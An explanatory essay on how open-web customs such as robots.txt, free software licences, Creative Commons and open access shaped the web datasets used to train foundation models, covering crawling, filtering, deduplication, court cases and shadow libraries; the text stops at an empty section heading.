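# How open-web and free-culture norms shaped the datasets behind foundation models

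## How a web page becomes training data

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks, such as answering questions, translating or writing software. The models behind today's chatbots learn mainly from text, most of which comes from public websites such as news pages, forums, shops, encyclopedias and personal blogs. Few of the people who wrote that text had AI training in mind. They published under customs that had developed on the web since the early 1990s. Website owners let search engines copy their pages and used a small text file to ask them to stay out of certain parts of a site. Many authors also attached licences that allowed others to copy and adapt their work, a practice its supporters call free culture.

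Since about 2021, programmers, artists, publishers and courts have argued over whether open-web and free-culture norms cover building AI models. The dispute depends on how developers gather and process web pages, and on basic points of copyright law.

### From page to corpus

A model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text, code or images that developers have filtered, rather than from the raw web. Large companies now disclose little about their corpora. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* cites OpenAI and Meta, which stopped describing their data for competitive reasons. Much public knowledge therefore comes from developers who publish their methods, such as the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the steps behind a language model of that name.

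The process starts with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages by following links. Several AI companies run their own crawlers. Many other developers take pages from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives its archive away. In November 2026 Common Crawl released a crawl of 2.2 billion pages. Even a crawl of that size is a small sample of the web, as the organisation's crawl engineer told Baack in 2023. The crawler takes only some pages from each site, and it takes more from sites that many other sites link to, directly or through a few intermediate sites.

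Common Crawl stores each page with its HTML markup in WARC files. It also publishes files that hold only plain text. The August 2026 crawl contains 84.78 tebibytes of compressed WARC files and 5.84 tebibytes of text files (Common Crawl, 2026).

Many developers avoid the small files, even though the text in them is already extracted. Menus, headers and advertisements surround the writing on most pages, and software has to guess which part is the main body. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, went back to the raw pages because the extracted text still contained menus and boilerplate. The Allen Institute also did its own extraction.

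The pages are then filtered. *Olmo 3*'s developers blocked lists of spam and adult sites, then removed pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and kept only English. These rules are crude, and small changes to them can greatly change how much text is kept. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that a conventional set of rules kept only 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents. The rules removed pages with formulas. After the team dropped five rules, loosened three and exempted mathematics, science and code, 34.2 billion documents remained.

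Many developers also score pages for quality. They give a small program examples of writing they consider good and examples of ordinary web text, and the program rates every page by how closely it resembles the good ones. The Allen Institute's good examples included conversations with chatbots and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple words. Because the score measures resemblance to the chosen examples, an accurate, well-written page can still score badly.

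The same text appears many times in a crawl because crawlers revisit sites and sites copy one another. Exact copies are easy to find by computing a short fingerprint of each document, and the program keeps one document per fingerprint. For near-copies, developers mostly use a method called MinHash, which treats a document as a set of short overlapping runs of words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long, so the program computes a list of numbers for each document so that two documents agree on any one number with probability *s*. *MoganBert-TR* uses 14 groups of eight numbers and flags two documents if they agree on all eight in at least one group. The chance that a pair is flagged is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77 percent when *s*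 is 0.75 and about 5 percent when *s* is 0.5.

The developers of *Olmo 3* counted the web documents that remained after each stage:

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After rules and language filter | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
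| In the final mixture | 3.15 billion |

Only about one document in 80 remains at the end of the process. But many of those removed are copies or pages in other languages, so the figure does not mean that the developers rejected 79 of every 80 pieces of writing.

The final mixture combines web pages with other sources. In *Olmo 3*, web pages supply 76.1 percent of the main corpus, academic PDFs 13.6 percent and program code 6.9 percent. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04 percent. The developers set the proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and using the results to predict which mixture would suit the large model. The resulting mixture contains far more science and software than the web does. They also repeated the best-scoring pages. In one illustration in the *Olmo 3* report, the bottom 40 percent of pages are removed and the top 5 percent appear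 seven times each.

Finally, a program splits the text into tokens, the units a language model processes, and replaces each with a number. Tokens are on average a little shorter than an English word, and *Olmo 3*'s main corpus came to 5.93 trillion of them. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the model's internal values to reduce the errors. It is then very hard to remove a single page from the model. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) records discussions among engineers, publishers and AI companies at a 2024 meeting of the Internet Architecture Board, which looks after the internet's long-term technical direction. Participants noted that a model draws on all of its training for every task and cannot set part of it aside.

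### Reach, request, licence and law

A crawler can download any web page that isn't behind a login or a paywall, unless the server blocks the crawler's network address. Some of the documents it can reach were never meant to be public, so when the Allen Institute collected PDFs from the web, it removed types such as bank statements.

Website operators usually ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a text file that names crawlers and the parts of the site they should avoid. If a site has no such file, crawlers may fetch anything on the server. Compliance with the file is voluntary. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) described the convention as "not enforced by anybody". The formal version, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), likewise states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

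A licence is a copyright owner's permission to copy and reuse a work. It can be more or less permissive than a site's robots.txt file. An encyclopedia may let anyone copy its articles but ask a particular crawler to keep off its servers, while a newspaper may welcome search crawlers and license nothing. An archive's terms are also separate from the licences of the pages it contains. Under the heading "Data License", *CORTEX* (2026), a project for organising web text, cites Common Crawl's liberal terms of use. Those terms govern people's use of the files they download from Common Crawl, but cannot grant rights held by the pages' copyright owners.

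The law may also allow copying without a licence. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes down an original text, with no need for registration or a © sign, so almost every reasonably long blog post or forum comment has a copyright owner. Anyone may use the facts and ideas in a text, but making a training corpus normally involves copying the text itself.

In the United States, the main exception to copyright is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges decide each case by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was taken, and the effect on its market. Common Crawl relies on fair use for its own copying. According to Baack, that is why it takes only samples of sites, collects few images and distributes its data in a form that makes individual pages awkward to read.

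The European Union has no general fair use rule, but its 2019 copyright directive created two exceptions for text and data mining. They allow people with lawful access to a work to copy it for automated analysis. The first covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural institutions, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. The second is broader and covers everyone else, but rightholders can opt out, and for material online the opt-out should be machine-readable.

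Terms of service bind people by contract, and someone who opens an account or clicks a button to accept them has usually agreed. The case against a crawler's operator is weaker if the terms are only linked at the bottom of an open page, and may depend on whether the operator knew of them. A company that later downloads the same page from an archive has normally made no agreement with the website. Some US courts have also refused to enforce terms that amount to a private copyright rule.

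Copyright and robots.txt have conflicting defaults. As Nottingham and Krishnan observe, copyright in effect requires owners to opt in before their work is used, while crawling goes ahead unless they opt out. An author who does nothing therefore withholds permission under copyright but lets crawlers access the whole site under robots.txt.

### A blog post from 2012

In an invented example, a hobbyist who repairs old radios writes a 900-word post in March 2012 about replacing the capacitors in a 1950s receiver. The hobbyist publishes it on a small personal site that has no robots.txt file. A badge in the footer links to a Creative Commons licence, one of a set of standard licences for sharing work. This one lets anyone copy the post for non-commercial purposes if they credit the author.

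The author is consulted only once, when choosing a licence. The Creative Commons website lets authors choose whether to allow commercial uses and changes to the work. This author disallows commercial uses, which the version of the licence then current defined as those "primarily intended for or directed toward commercial advantage or private monetary compensation". The author could also have read in the plain-language summary that the licence did not affect fair use or other copyright exceptions.

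A few weeks later Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, looks for robots.txt, finds none and fetches the post. Nobody contacts the author, but the visit leaves a line in the server's log with the crawler's name and the address of a page that explains it. Common Crawl published *2012 Crawl Data Now Available* (2012) on 16 July, and Search Engine Land's *Common Crawl Makes New Web Data Available, Launches Coding Contest* described the archive to the search industry as material for research, with prizes for work on job trends and social impact. The following year Common Crawl's *A Look Inside Our 210TB 2012 Web Corpus* (2013) counted 3.83 billion documents and noted that many came from blog hosts such as blogspot.com and wordpress.com. A very attentive author could therefore have known that strangers might copy the post and analyse it in bulk, but could hardly have foreseen chatbots that write fluent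 prose, because the neural network design behind them dates from 2017.

The stored copy then sits on Amazon's servers, where anyone can download it. If the post's author learns of CCBot and wants to block it, Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two lines to add to robots.txt, but these only stop future visits. Without them, later crawls pick up the post again if it is still online. A dataset can draw on several of these crawls; *CuraWeb*, for example, uses releases from 2013 to 2024.

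The remaining steps happen on developers' own machines, where the author can neither see them nor object. Extraction keeps the paragraphs about capacitors but drops the footer, including the licence badge. A developer who has kept the web address could go back and check the licence, but would have to do this for billions of pages. Filtering may remove the post if a rule that counts letters classifies its long table of part numbers as garbage. If another site has copied the post, deduplication may discard the original. The *Olmo 3* developers kept whichever near-copy Common Crawl had fetched most recently, and that copy may carry no licence or author's name. If the post scores well, the model may be trained on it several times.

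Creative Commons advises that developers who want to follow the non-commercial condition must keep every stage free of commercial gain, from copying the data to sharing the trained model. The condition cannot be applied later, when a business asks a general-purpose model about radios, so a commercial developer who wanted to comply would have to leave the post out of the training data.

However, the developer may not have to comply. The licence matters only where copyright law requires permission, and Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) says the law often allows training without permission. Creative Commons therefore tells authors that a stricter licence is not an effective way to prevent training. Displaying the licence may even have worked against the author's wishes, since Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports that people often take a CC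 licence as permission to train.

The author could not have reserved rights in the post under the EU's mining exception in 2012, because the exception did not exist yet. A reservation added now would come after years of copying. Participants at the 2024 workshop saw the same problem with every opt-out system. Older pages contain no preference about AI, because their authors had never heard of it, so they count as available.

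Both sides in this example followed the customs of 2012. The robots.txt convention came from a mailing list of robot authors in 1994, after crawlers had overloaded servers with requests and, on some sites, triggered scripts that cast votes. Creative Commons wrote its licences for people who wanted to share and build on each other's work. Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded Common Crawl in 2007. He later explained, in an interview that Baack quotes, that he did so because he feared Google would become a "monopoly of innovation". The historical question is which customs made it possible to collect the web for training, and what their creators wanted them for.

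## Robots.txt and the right to crawl, 1994 to 2022

One of these customs began as a way to protect small servers. In the early 1990s, many websites ran on one modest machine that also did other work, and a badly written crawler could bring it down. Martijn Koster, a software engineer at the British company Nexor, ran one of these servers. He wrote in *Robots in the Web* (1995) that a crawler had crashed it with 170 requests in a row as late as April 1995.

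### A request among robot authors

Koster didn't want to get rid of crawlers, which most people then called robots. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) asked programmers to name their robots, send an email address with each request and fetch pages slowly, ideally one every five minutes. He also asked them to suspend a robot when they went away for the weekend, because nobody else could fix it. Since they were using other people's machines, he told them to "Do something back" and publish the raw results, which would save others from crawling the same pages.

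On 25 February 1994, Koster brought the proposal for a common file to a wider audience in *Important* (1994), a message to www-talk, a mailing list for the web's early developers. Koster had set up a web page with a list of all known robots and a draft standard that would let server operators tell robots where they could go. The standard required no changes to servers, browsers or protocols. Koster called it "a partial solution" and reported that the major robot writers were in favour.

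Members of a separate mailing list then settled the details. Pierce reports in *The text file that runs the internet* (2024) that they also shortened the file's name from RobotsNotWanted.txt to robots.txt. They reached a consensus on 30 June, and three days later Koster told www-talk in *ANNOUNCE* (1994) that most working robots either followed the standard or soon would. The Web Robots Pages' *WWW Robots Mailing List* describes the list as a technical forum for the "authors, maintainers and administrators" of robots. The agreement was therefore mainly among people who ran crawlers, some of whom also ran servers, and people who only wrote web pages had little part in it.

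A voluntary request worked because server administrators and robot authors could find one another. *The Web Robots FAQ*, on the Web Robots Pages, advised administrators of overloaded servers to look up the robot on Koster's list and email the person responsible. Robot authors also corrected each other in public. In October 1994 Nick Arnett warned www-talk readers that an indexing crawler would hit their servers "fairly hard", and Roy Fielding, another member, called this "just plain irresponsible". Connolly (1994), in *No Nasty Robots!*, added that his own company's crawler had visited no site more than once a minute, and that a colleague had arranged this in only a few hours. Compliance took little work, while a robot author who ignored the guidelines could expect complaints from the people whose servers the robot depended on.

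Koster also thought that a robot's purpose mattered. In 1995 he suggested that the community might accept a robot if its data then became available to them, and doubted that they should accept one that benefited a single user. But robots.txt had no way to express that condition.

### How the rules work

A robots.txt file for the radio hobbyist's site might look like this (the robots' names are invented):

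```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Disallow: /search

User-agent: PhotoBot
Disallow: /photos/
Allow: /photos/press/

User-agent: GreedyBot
Disallow: /
```

The file has three groups, each with a User-agent line followed by rules. A crawler looks for a group with its own name and follows only that group. If it finds none, it follows the wildcard group, marked with an asterisk. GreedyBot should therefore stay off the whole site, and an unknown crawler should avoid the drafts and the search pages. PhotoBot may fetch the drafts, because its own group doesn't mention them and the wildcard group doesn't apply to it.

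Each rule applies to every address that begins with its path. "Disallow: /search" covers search results pages, but also an article at /searchlights.html. When two rules match the same address, the longer one wins. PhotoBot may fetch a picture in /photos/press/ because the rule allowing /photos/press/ has 14 characters, while the rule forbidding /photos/ has eight.

This was not always the rule. The 1994 version had only Disallow. In *RFC, draft 1*, Koster (1996) added Allow but told crawlers to apply the first matching rule in the file. Under that rule, PhotoBot would have stopped at "Disallow: /photos/" and skipped the press pictures. Developers continued to interpret such files differently for years, which Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) cited as one reason for a formal standard.

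### What the file leaves out

Every robots.txt rule concerns whether a crawler may fetch an address. A site owner can't use the file to allow a search index but forbid republication, or to allow research but forbid a commercial product. Koster (1996) described a version of this problem in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, observing that owners used Disallow both for pages they didn't want robots to fetch and for pages they merely didn't want in an index. Koster preferred to solve this with a tag inside the page. Search engines adopted such tags, including one that keeps a page out of their results, but the tags covered little beyond search.

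To exclude one crawler, a site owner has to know its name, and the crawler has to identify itself honestly. The wildcard group covers unknown crawlers, but using it to block every crawler also removes the site from search engines unless the owner lists exceptions. Some sites made an exception only for Google. *The googlebot monopoly* argues that many web developers copied this arrangement without intending to shut out rival search engines or archives.

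Many web authors can't edit robots.txt themselves. The file sits at the top level of a server, so someone who publishes pages on a university's or company's server depends on its administrator to change it. Koster called this "the most painful operational problem" with the standard, and suggested page-level tags partly for this reason.

Finally, robots.txt treats the absence of a rule as permission. In *RE*, a reply sent from Microsoft, Kanazawa (1996) pointed out that Koster's draft didn't specify what a crawler should do when no rule matched an address. Kanazawa conceded that some might think it polite to stay away, but argued that owners wanted people to find their sites and would complain to the search engine if they had forgotten to add a line that let its crawler in. This argument works for search, where an owner who does nothing usually gains visitors, but it gives no reason to assume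 consent to uses that bring the owner nothing. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that some publishers have since reversed the default.

### Copies in exchange for visitors

As the web grew, peer pressure among robot authors mattered less, and most site owners had a commercial reason to admit the largest crawlers because search engines sent readers to the pages they copied. Tony Stubblebine, chief executive of the publishing platform Medium, told Pierce that Google copied the whole site and sent back "a significant amount of traffic", which suited both companies. Google's John Mueller said that nearly all well-known search engines complied with robots.txt because they didn't want to annoy people.

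Site owners and search engines needed no contract because each could hurt the other. A site that blocked Google lost readers, and a search engine that ignored owners' wishes risked losing pages its users wanted. Google had more power, since it could do without almost any single site, but the arrangement was stable as long as crawler operators needed continued access and site owners got visitors.

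Neither incentive was as strong for a company that collected data to build a competing service. Bidder's Edge, which gathered listings from several auction sites, crawled eBay despite eBay's robots.txt file. eBay sued for trespass, meaning interference with its servers, rather than copyright infringement, and in 2000 a federal judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop. eWeek's *No Bots Allowed!* (2001) reports that the judge relied partly on the robots.txt file, which eBay's lawyer had compared to a no-trespassing sign.

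Koster disliked this use of the convention. In the same article he said that administrators could use the file to curb abuse, but that blocking bots merely to keep them from public content was not "in the spirit of free information exchange". He no longer planned to take the file to a standards body, although in 1996 he had recommended a formal standard for any future version. An informal convention might carry less weight in court, and he thought that might be no bad thing for people who wanted an open internet. Both sides of the later dispute over AI can find support in Koster's writing. His 1993 guidelines told robot authors to respect server maintainers' wishes, but he didn't think those wishes should decide who could read a public page.

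### The Internet Archive's change of policy

The Internet Archive, a US nonprofit that preserves web pages and shows them through its Wayback Machine, at first gave robots.txt more power than search engines did. The file controlled both what the Archive collected and what visitors could see of pages already collected. Kimpton, writing for the Archive, described this as an opt-out approach that had worked well since 2001. Most owners, once they understood the copies were for a library, chose to stay visible. The policy, as inkdroid quotes it, also let archivists ask people to prove they owned a site by editing its robots.txt file.

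When a site closed, a company could buy its expired domain name, put up a placeholder page and block all crawlers with robots.txt. The Internet Archive then hid every earlier page at that address, including pages the new owner had never controlled. In *Robots.txt meant for search engines don't work well for web archives* (2017), the Archive reported almost daily complaints about such disappearances. It had already stopped consulting robots.txt for US government and military sites and was "looking to do this more broadly", though it still accepted removal requests by email.

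Pierce describes the Archive staff's 2017 statement as an announcement that the Archive would no longer abide by robots.txt, but the statement didn't go that far. However, an update to *The googlebot monopoly* reports that by 2021 the Archive was saving pages despite a block.

Archivists had good reasons for the change, since any later owner of a site could erase its old pages from the record. Several readers suggested a narrower solution at the time, which was to follow the file as it stood on the day of each visit. The blog inkdroid (2017) objected to the broader plan, arguing that robots.txt gave publishers a small, visible say in what an archive kept, and that without it they would turn to blocking network addresses, which outsiders can't see. The post predicted an arms race between archives and unwilling sites. Something close to that has happened, mainly because of AI companies. Techdirt's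 *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that large newspapers had begun blocking the Archive for fear that AI companies would take training data from its collections.

In this episode, a respected nonprofit concluded that rules written for search engines need not bind a crawler with a different purpose. Companies that train models could later make the same argument, though they would have less public sympathy.

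### The formal standard of 2022

Google started work on a formal standard in 2019, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022. Koster wrote it with three Google employees. Among other technical questions, it settled which rule applies when several match a URL, choosing the longest. Under the standard, crawlers must read at least the first 500 kibibytes of a file and should generally not rely on a stored copy for more than 24 hours.

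RFC 9309 kept the permissive default and in one respect extended it. Koster's 1996 draft recommended that a robot stay off the whole site if the server denied it access to robots.txt. Under RFC 9309, a crawler may treat the same denial as if no file existed, and fetch anything on the site. The crawler must initially assume that the whole site is closed only if a server or network failure prevents it from reaching the file.

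The wording on obligation also became softer. A June draft from the IETF (2022) described rules that crawlers "are expected to obey", which the final text changed to "requested to honor". The document's capitalised MUSTs define what a compliant crawler does, but compliance is voluntary. Because the rules don't control access, Koster and colleagues advise owners who need real protection to use a measure such as a password. They also warn that listing a private directory in robots.txt makes its location public.

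The new standard still had no way to say what a crawler's operator could do with a page. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later.

### The custom in US courts

Between 2003 and 2022, US judges decided several cases that AI developers and their opponents now cite, and the search-engine bargain influenced the result in most of them.

*Kelly v. Arriba Soft* concerned an image search engine whose crawler copied full-size pictures from websites, made thumbnails and deleted the large copies. Leslie Kelly, a photographer, found 35 of his pictures in the results and sued. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the thumbnails were fair use. Kelly had made the photographs as art, while Arriba used the thumbnails to help people find things. The thumbnails were also too low in resolution to replace the originals, and could lead people to Kelly's site.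 The court left open whether Arriba could display the full-size pictures within its pages.

The decision helps AI developers because it protects a company that copies whole works as a step towards something with a different purpose. But the judges relied on the fact that a thumbnail couldn't compete with the photograph. It is harder to say that about a model that produces pictures or articles for the same market.

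In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal trial court in Nevada relied heavily on the custom of using robots.txt and page tags to signal permission. Blake Field, a lawyer, posted 51 of his writings on his own website and set its robots.txt file to admit all robots. Google showed users stored copies of pages through "Cached" links unless the owner had added a "no-archive" tag. Field knew about the tag but left it out, then sued for $2.55 million. The court ruled for Google on several grounds, including fair use and implied licence, meaning permission that a court infers from conduct. Because Field knew how Google would use his pages and how to prevent it, the court treated his silence as consent.

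This ruling gives AI developers only limited support. Field knew of the specific use and of a well-known way to refuse it, whereas the radio hobbyist of 2012 knew of neither. Field also challenged only the copies Google showed to users, not the first copy its crawler made. And a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a federal judge in New York refused to infer a licence from the absence of robots.txt restrictions. Meltwater sold excerpts from news articles that its crawlers had collected. The judge reasoned that Meltwater's argument would make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorised use, and that a missing robots.txt rule doesn't show agreement about how much a company may copy or for what purpose.

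The ruling in *Authors Guild v. Google* applied more broadly because it didn't depend on any invitation to crawlers. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books, many still in copyright, without asking their authors. Users could search the full text but saw only short snippets, each about an eighth of a page. Google also withheld one page in ten so that nobody could assemble a whole book from repeated searches. In 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled that this was fair use. The judges accepted that a search tool needs the complete text, and that Google's profit motive didn't outweigh the new purpose. They also approved of research that counts how often words appear across the collection.

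Of the four main cases, this one most helps people who copy entire works for computer analysis. But the judges approved a service whose snippets gave readers information about books and very little of their text, and they examined Google's restrictions in detail before doing so. They had no reason to consider a system that learns from books and then writes new text, so later judges had to decide how far the reasoning extends to AI training.

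*hiQ v. LinkedIn* was about access rather than copyright. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. LinkedIn's robots.txt file barred most automated visitors but allowed some, including Google. In 2017 LinkedIn demanded that hiQ stop, citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. hiQ sued and won a temporary order that kept its access open. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019. The Supreme Court then told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of a new ruling on the same law, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. The judges thought that visiting a page open to everyone was probably not access "without authorization", even after the owner had objected. They also worried that companies like LinkedIn could otherwise decide who may use publicly visible information.

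hiQ v. LinkedIn did not establish a general right to scrape public websites, though people often cite it for one. The judges ruled only on a temporary order, and noted that website owners might still sue for trespass, copyright infringement or breach of contract. LinkedIn pursued a contract claim, and in November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, though some of hiQ's defences remained for trial. The companies settled the following month, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

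## Free software, Creative Commons and open access, 1989 to 2012

Robots.txt covers only fetching, and copyright reserves most uses of the fetched copy to the author. From the 1980s onwards, programmers, lawyers and scientists looked for ways to open some of those uses to everyone. Their founding texts set out what re-users could do and the conditions they had to meet. AI developers have since trained models on software, writing and research released on those terms.

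### Free software and the GNU licence

Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced the GNU Project in 1983 to build an operating system that anyone could copy and change. He founded the Free Software Foundation two years later and published a definition of free software in February 1986, according to the foundation's slides for FOSDEM, a developers' conference. The foundation's *What is Free Software?* gives the current definition, which lists four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to publish one's own modified versions. The foundation added the freedom to run the program, numbered zero, after about 1990, when it realised that it had left out the most basic freedom.

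Freedom zero gives the author no say in how people use a program. In the foundation's words, "it is the user's purpose that matters, not the developer's purpose". A licence that forbids commercial use therefore doesn't count as free, and neither does one that the author can revoke or tighten later. The foundation still defends this principle. In April 2026, Slashdot reported that the foundation had rejected "responsible AI" licences, which restrict how people may use a program, arguing that they also prevent uses for the common good.

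The free software definition helps AI developers less than it might seem, because freedom zero concerns running software. The freedom to study a program is meant for people who want to understand or change it. The definition doesn't mention software that learns to write programs from millions of existing ones.

The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License, version 1* (1989), usually called the GPL, gave these principles legal force. Programmers who use it keep their copyright but let anyone copy, change and even sell the program, on certain conditions. Whoever distributes a modified version must license the whole of it to everyone, free of charge, on the same terms, a condition known as copyleft or share-alike. They must also make the source code available. A company could improve a GPL text editor and use it in its own offices without publishing anything, but if it sold the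 improved editor, its customers would be entitled to the code and could give it away.

Other programmers preferred permissive licences such as the MIT licence, which require re-users to do little more than keep the copyright notice and licence text. A coding model that reproduces someone's code without the notice may breach even these terms.

The 1989 licence applies share-alike to any work that contains the program "or a portion of it", changed or unchanged. It makes an exception for "mere aggregation", so an unrelated program on the same disk doesn't become subject to the GPL. A training corpus is much like that disk, so the licence would cover each GPL file in the corpus but not the other files. A trained model is harder to classify, because whether it contains a portion of a file may depend on how much of that file it can reproduce.

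### Creative Commons and Wikipedia

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Stanford, wanted similar freedoms for writing, music and pictures. In *Free Culture* (2004), he argued that US copyright had once mainly regulated publishers. People could read, lend or resell a printed book without making a copy, so copyright law did not restrict these uses. On a computer, nearly every use makes a copy, so copyright now covered ordinary activities that had always been unregulated. Congress had also repeatedly lengthened copyright terms. Lessig represented the online publisher Eric Eldred in a challenge to the latest extension, which the Supreme Court rejected in 2003.

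Both sides of the AI dispute can use this argument. Training involves copies that nobody reads, and an AI developer can say, with Lessig, that a technical copy shouldn't bring an otherwise free activity under copyright. But Lessig was mainly worried that large media companies would control what others could build. Creative Commons expressed a similar worry about AI in its 2026 update on licensing, that knowledge is moving into proprietary systems run by a few companies. Lessig also complained that fair use in practice meant the right to hire a lawyer, and AI companies can afford lawyers more easily than the amateur artists and small publishers he had in mind.

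Lessig and others founded Creative Commons in 2001, and it issued its first licences in December 2002. Authors build a licence from four elements:

- Attribution (BY) requires re-users to credit the author.
- ShareAlike (SA) requires them to release adaptations under the same licence.
- NonCommercial (NC) permits only non-commercial uses.
- NoDerivatives (ND) forbids them to share altered versions.

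Attribution was optional at first, but nearly everyone chose it, so Creative Commons made it part of every licence in 2004. That left six combinations, because ShareAlike, which sets terms for adaptations, cannot be used with NoDerivatives, which forbids them.

Each Creative Commons licence had a machine-readable version so that search engines could find works that people were free to reuse. Aaron Swartz, then a teenage programmer, helped to design these versions. But Creative Commons had not planned for machines to learn from the works themselves. Its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, published in September 2026, acknowledges that the organisation's earlier advice was "developed for a world of reuse by people".

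Wikipedia, which began in 2001, first used the GNU Free Documentation License, a share-alike licence written for software manuals and poorly suited to an encyclopedia. Anyone who reprinted even a short article was supposed to include the full text of the licence. Editors also couldn't mix Wikipedia articles with material under the Creative Commons share-alike licence, because each licence required the combined work to be released under its own terms. In November 2008 the Free Software Foundation released a new version with a temporary clause that let Wikipedia switch to the Creative Commons licence. About three-quarters of some 17,500 voters supported the change, which took effect in June 2009. Contributors also agreed that a link to the article was enough credit, without a list of authors' names.

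Wikipedia could change the terms of millions of contributions without asking every contributor because they had all accepted the old licence "or any later version". Many GPL programs carry the same wording. The Free Software Foundation could in principle publish a new version of the GPL with rules for AI, but this would do little for existing code. Under the 1989 text, anyone reusing such a program may follow either the version it names or a later one, so a company that disliked the new rules could keep to the old ones.

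### Open access to research

Scientists had a simpler reason to share, since journals don't normally pay them for articles and more readers means more citations. In December 2001 the Open Society Institute, George Soros's foundation network, invited campaigners to a meeting in Budapest. The declaration they published the following February, reproduced in the Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Read the Declaration*, defined open access as letting anyone read, copy and distribute research articles. It also let people index the articles with crawlers, "pass them as data to software" and put them to any other legal use.

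Of the movements' founding texts, the Budapest Open Access Initiative comes closest to permitting AI training in advance. It didn't exclude companies or require re-users to share their own results. It kept copyright only so that authors could prevent others from distorting their work and could insist on being "properly acknowledged and cited". A developer who trains a model on open-access articles is doing something the initiative expressly allowed. If the model then repeats a scientist's findings without naming the source, the scientist loses credit, the only reward open access was meant to preserve. Copyright may not help, because it doesn't protect findings.

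The Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) limited the permission to work that scholars chose to give away, which left out textbooks, most scholarly books, novels and news. The initiative didn't support open access against a copyright holder's wishes. It told readers who found an article elsewhere on the internet, with no sign of what its owner wanted, to ask before copying more than fair use allowed, whereas robots.txt allows crawlers to fetch any page that the site's owner hasn't disallowed.

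In 2012, ten years after the declaration, the initiative recommended the Creative Commons Attribution licence for research articles. Some scholars would now prefer stronger conditions. Martin Paul Eve expects academic work to have little legal protection against AI training, according to a summary of his argument in Library Learning Space (2025). But he thinks share-alike would be useful against large publishers, which could otherwise adapt open material for closed books without opening anything of their own.

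### Aaron Swartz and the shadow libraries

The Budapest campaigners wanted to open future research and left older articles until they had the money and permissions. Swartz thought this conceded too much. In the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* (2008), he wrote that publishers had locked up the world's scientific heritage and that people with access, such as students and librarians, had a duty to share it. He urged them to download journals and upload them to file-sharing networks.

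In late 2010 and early 2011, Swartz used the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network to download more than four million articles from JSTOR, a nonprofit library of academic journals. He used an automated script. When administrators blocked his laptop, he changed its network addresses and eventually connected it in a wiring closet. JSTOR settled with Swartz after he handed over the files. Federal prosecutors still charged him with wire fraud and with offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law LinkedIn later cited against hiQ. They didn't charge him with copyright infringement. By September 2012 he faced 13 felony counts. He killed himself in January 2013, aged 26, and the prosecutors dropped the case.

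Swartz never publicly explained what he meant to do with the articles. Prosecutors cited the manifesto as evidence that he planned to release them. But he had also helped a Stanford law student analyse more than 400,000 law review articles for links between funding and research, so he may have wanted to analyse JSTOR's collection in a similar way. The Budapest declaration allowed similar bulk analysis of open articles.

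Other people carried out the manifesto's programme by building collections known as shadow libraries. Library Genesis, which started in Russia around 2008, offered free copies of books and later of articles. Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, launched Sci-Hub in 2011. When a reader asked for an article, Sci-Hub fetched it through a university's subscription and kept a copy for the next reader. Daniel Himmelstein and colleagues found that by March 2017 Sci-Hub could supply about 69 percent of all scholarly articles and 85 percent of those in subscription journals.

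Elbakyan defended Sci-Hub by arguing that publishers' paywalls violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that everyone may share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The same article of the declaration also protects authors' material interests in their work. This is a weak objection to copying journal articles, because publishers, not authors, collect the subscription fees. It is a much stronger objection to copying novels and textbooks, which Library Genesis also copied and whose authors depend on sales. US courts rejected the defence of Sci-Hub, and in 2017 a judge awarded the publisher Elsevier $15 million in damages against Sci-Hub, Library Genesis and others.

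AI companies later used the same collections. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million books from shadow libraries, partly for training. Swartz and Elbakyan had justified unauthorised copying as a way to help readers who couldn't pay. That reasoning is hard to extend to a company that could have bought the books and charges for its product.

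### When licence conditions apply to training

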